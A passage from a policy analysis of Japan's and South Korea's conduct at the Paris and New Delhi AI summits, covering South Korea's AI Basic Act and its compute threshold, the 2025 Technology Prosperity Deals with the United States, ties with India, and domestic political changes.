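South Korea's law is a harder case because it includes duties for very large models. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, before the Paris summit, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, less than a month before the New Delhi summit. Its purpose clause combines protecting human rights with "strengthening national competitiveness", in the translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). South Korean lawmakers say that 80 to 90 per cent of the act is about promoting industry, according to Seungmin Helen Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

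The safety duties apply to what the government calls high-performance AI. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The draft decree quoted in Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* shows that this is the total used in training, although Helen Lee describes it as operations per second. At full speed, 10,000 chips that each do a million billion operations a second would take about 116 days to reach the threshold.

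According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a system that uses a large amount of computation must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights before its operator has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The draft rules described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* require reports to the government within a month of a material change or a new risk, and within seven days of a serious incident.

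South Korea's computation threshold is closer to the Seoul ministers' plans than anything in Japan's law. But the ministers wanted to define thresholds by the severity of the risk, and computation is only a rough guide to severity, since a smaller model trained with better methods can be more dangerous than a larger one. A developer whose model exceeds the South Korean threshold has to manage and report risks, but doesn't automatically have to withhold the model.

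The government also enforces the law lightly. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported in January, before Claude Mythos Preview, that officials believed no existing model, at home or abroad, met the criteria. Companies face no investigations or sanctions during a grace period of at least a year. After that, the maximum fine is 30 million won (about 20,300 dollars), which is negligible for a frontier developer and applies only if a company ignores an order to correct a violation. Officials called the duties a world first, which is doubtful because the EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

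Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, attributes the law's EU-style design to the science ministry's wish to legislate quickly and extend its authority to AI, and to the need to win over activist groups and progressive lawmakers. If so, the duties for large models are weak evidence that the government feared such models. Park argues that the ministry then softened the law through its implementing rules, as other countries turned to lighter regulation and South Korea tried to become one of the top three AI powers. The main changes concerned AI used in sensitive fields, not the largest models. Still, the same ministry sent Yoo to Paris and Bae to New Delhi, so its priorities at home are good evidence of what it wanted abroad.

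Growth-first policy therefore predicts both countries' signatures at both summits and most of what their delegates said. It doesn't fully explain Bae's silence about severe risks. A country with its own threshold benefits if others adopt one, because its rules then look less like a burden unique to its market. Bae could have presented the new duties as South Korea's follow-up to the Seoul summit, but he mentioned the act only in general terms. Discontent at home may have made him cautious. Helen Lee cites a December 2025 survey in which 98 per cent of 101 AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply with the act.

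### The technology agreements with the United States

Japan and South Korea each signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States in October 2025, four months before the New Delhi summit. Michael Kratsios signed both for the White House. Onoda Kimi, Japan's science and technology minister, signed in Tokyo on 28 October. Bae signed the next day during the APEC meetings in Gyeongju (New Kerala, *US-South Korea Tech Deal*).

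The AI part of the Japanese agreement has the title "Accelerating AI Adoption and Innovation". In the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), the two governments plan to:

- promote "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and an AI ecosystem led by the two countries;
- export Japanese and American hardware, models and applications;
- enforce and strengthen existing protections for sensitive technologies;
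- make their guidelines for AI development more compatible.

They also plan to refocus the partnership between Japan's AI safety institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on "a shared mission to promote AI innovation". The institutes are to work on metrology, the science of measurement, and industry standards. They are also meant to improve understanding of advanced models, but the stated purpose is "to drive continued AI adoption". The institutes could test for dangerous capabilities under this wording, but it is a disappointing mandate for bodies that governments set up to study risks. The agreement creates no legal obligations and commits no money, and either side can end it.

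The South Korean agreement is similar. In *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), the White House described the work of both countries' institutes as refocused on "metrology and standards innovation" and said the United States would work with South Korea to reduce burdens on technology companies. Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* adds that the plans include safety standards and that the pact is not binding.

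Much of the language probably came from the US government. The American Institute of Physics noted that both deals closely resembled one the United States had signed with Britain in September (AIP 2025). The British agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, also gives the two countries' institutes a shared mission to promote "secure AI innovation". Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement, while Japan and South Korea had signed it, so accepting this language is weak evidence of how a government treats summit declarations.

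Press reports give direct evidence of why the two countries wanted the deals. Japan and the United States aimed to counter China together, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S. to Enhance Cooperation on Rare Earths, AI* (2025). Ha Jungwoo, South Korea's presidential secretary for AI, said that joint research and exports would help his country become one of the top three AI powers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea and U.S. Sign 'Technology Prosperity Deal (TPD)'*. The Asia Business Daily (2025) also reported that the deal appeared to ease South Korean concern about being on an American list of "sensitive" countries. These are good reasons to stay close to Washington, but none of them is about the summits.

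Both governments signed the Paris statement even though the United States refused, which suggests that they were not simply following Washington. AI already mattered to the alliance by then. Ichikawa notes that Ishiba and Trump agreed that same month, February 2025, to work together to lead the world in developing AI. Both governments signed alongside the United States in New Delhi, but so did almost everyone else, so this is only weak evidence that they were following Washington.

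It is harder to dismiss the weaker explanation that the October agreements may have made ministers less willing to talk about safety in New Delhi. Bae and Kratsios used the summit to agree on a working group to carry out their deal, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Korea-U.S. Technology Prosperity MOU Implementation Working Group* (2026). A speech about risk thresholds on the same day would have been awkward.

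But there is no evidence that American officials asked either government for restraint. South Korea let its duties for large models take effect less than three months after signing its deal with the United States, even though those duties may apply to American developers. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check whether they comply before they launch a product there. The grace period isn't a sign of American pressure either, because the South Korean government had already raised the idea in September, and Helen Lee links it to requests from domestic businesses. Japan's deal didn't stop Takaichi from endorsing language on the controlled release of frontier models in her July 2026 statement with Modi.

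### India and the Global South

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's reasons for wanting good relations with India the month before the New Delhi summit, in *日印AI協力イニシアティブ（JAI）* (2026) ("Japan–India AI Cooperation Initiative"). They included economic security, helping Japanese companies enter a growing market, and bringing some of India's growth into Japan's economy. The planned projects include traffic data in Delhi, forest data in West Bengal and support for data centres in Maharashtra. Under governance, the ministry lists cooperation through GPAI and the Hiroshima AI Process. None of the listed projects is specifically about severe risks.

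Ichikawa adds a strategic reason: China is trying to increase its influence in developing countries, and Japan wants to keep building its own ties there. The report received funding from the Japanese government, so its account is sympathetic, but the foreign ministry's plans for India are consistent with it.

There is less evidence about South Korea's reasons. The main evidence is Bae's stated wish to expand AI diplomacy with the Global South, and there is no known South Korean document comparable to the Japanese paper.

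A wish to support India explains Japan's acceptance of the New Delhi declaration well, since Takaichi praised India's vision and Japan had co-chaired a working group. It explains the Paris decisions less well. India co-chaired that summit, so signing the statement would have pleased Modi too. But India also helped found the public-interest AI platform announced in the statement, and neither Japan nor South Korea joined it, though governments that mainly wanted to support India would have had good reason to.

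It is also doubtful that pleasing India required silence on frontier risk. Canada's minister spoke in the same session as Bae and announced support for research on controlling advanced AI. The wish to support the host explains why Takaichi praised the summit, but not why she left out Japan's own safety institute.

### Signing costs nothing

Trisha Ray argues that the host largely determines how a summit turns out. If so, guests may as well sign a text that doesn't bind them, which is consistent with Japan and South Korea signing the declarations at both summits.

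But the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, which was not binding on them either, so they evidently saw some disadvantage in signing. There is none for a government that objects to nothing in the text. The explanation that the declarations were not binding therefore depends partly on domestic policy, because a government that puts growth first will find little to object to in a declaration about adoption and investment.

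In the autumn of 2026, Japan declined to sign the outcome document of the French meeting on AI security. This fits the explanation above, because it shows that Japan doesn't sign every document a friendly host offers.

The Seoul statement was not binding either. If signing a non-binding statement commits a government to little, then Japan and South Korea committed to little when they endorsed the detailed passages on weapons and loss of control in 2024, and the step down to the Paris statement was smaller than a comparison of the two texts suggests. Pressing France or India for stronger wording would have been harder, because it would have taken officials' time and some goodwill, and neither government is known to have done it.

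The explanation is a little awkward for Japan, whose approach to AI rests on the belief that voluntary rules work. Ichikawa argues that they may work there because most Japanese businesses accept and follow such norms. Officials who believe voluntary rules work at home can't easily claim that the wording of a voluntary declaration doesn't matter. This is less of a problem for South Korea, which has put at least some duties into law.

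### Changes of government

South Korea had an acting president during the Paris summit because parliament had impeached Yoon after he declared martial law in December 2024. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition's candidate, won the 2025 presidential election. In Japan, Ishiba was prime minister during the Paris summit, and Takaichi had replaced him by late October 2025.

South Korean politicians kept working on AI during the crisis. Kyoungjin Choi notes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The act merged 19 bills and had wide support from both sides. Less than two months later, the acting government sent a cabinet minister to Paris and planned a bid to lead the institutes' network. Japan, which had no comparable crisis, sent a more junior politician. If distraction were the main cause, South Korea should have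 done less than Japan.

The crisis may still have had smaller effects. It could explain why no South Korean president spoke in Paris. Perhaps it also explains why the bid failed, since other members may have hesitated to choose a country whose government could change within months. This is a guess, and it concerns South Korea's influence more than its views.

Both countries had new leaders by the New Delhi summit, but their representatives said no more about frontier safety there than before, and Bae did not repeat Lee's warning to the Security Council. South Korea's behaviour at the summits hardly changed even though the presidency had passed to another party, which suggests that ministries rather than leaders decided most of what the country signed and said there.

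A shortage of expertise is a more plausible explanation for Japan's acceptance than a change of prime minister. Ichikawa notes that few Japanese officials outside the communications and economy ministries know much about AI, because civil servants usually join for life. A foreign ministry with few specialists might well accept a host's text without asking what had happened to the thresholds from Seoul. But the communications ministry had noticed the shift away from safety in Paris, so at least some Japanese officials understood what the statement left out.
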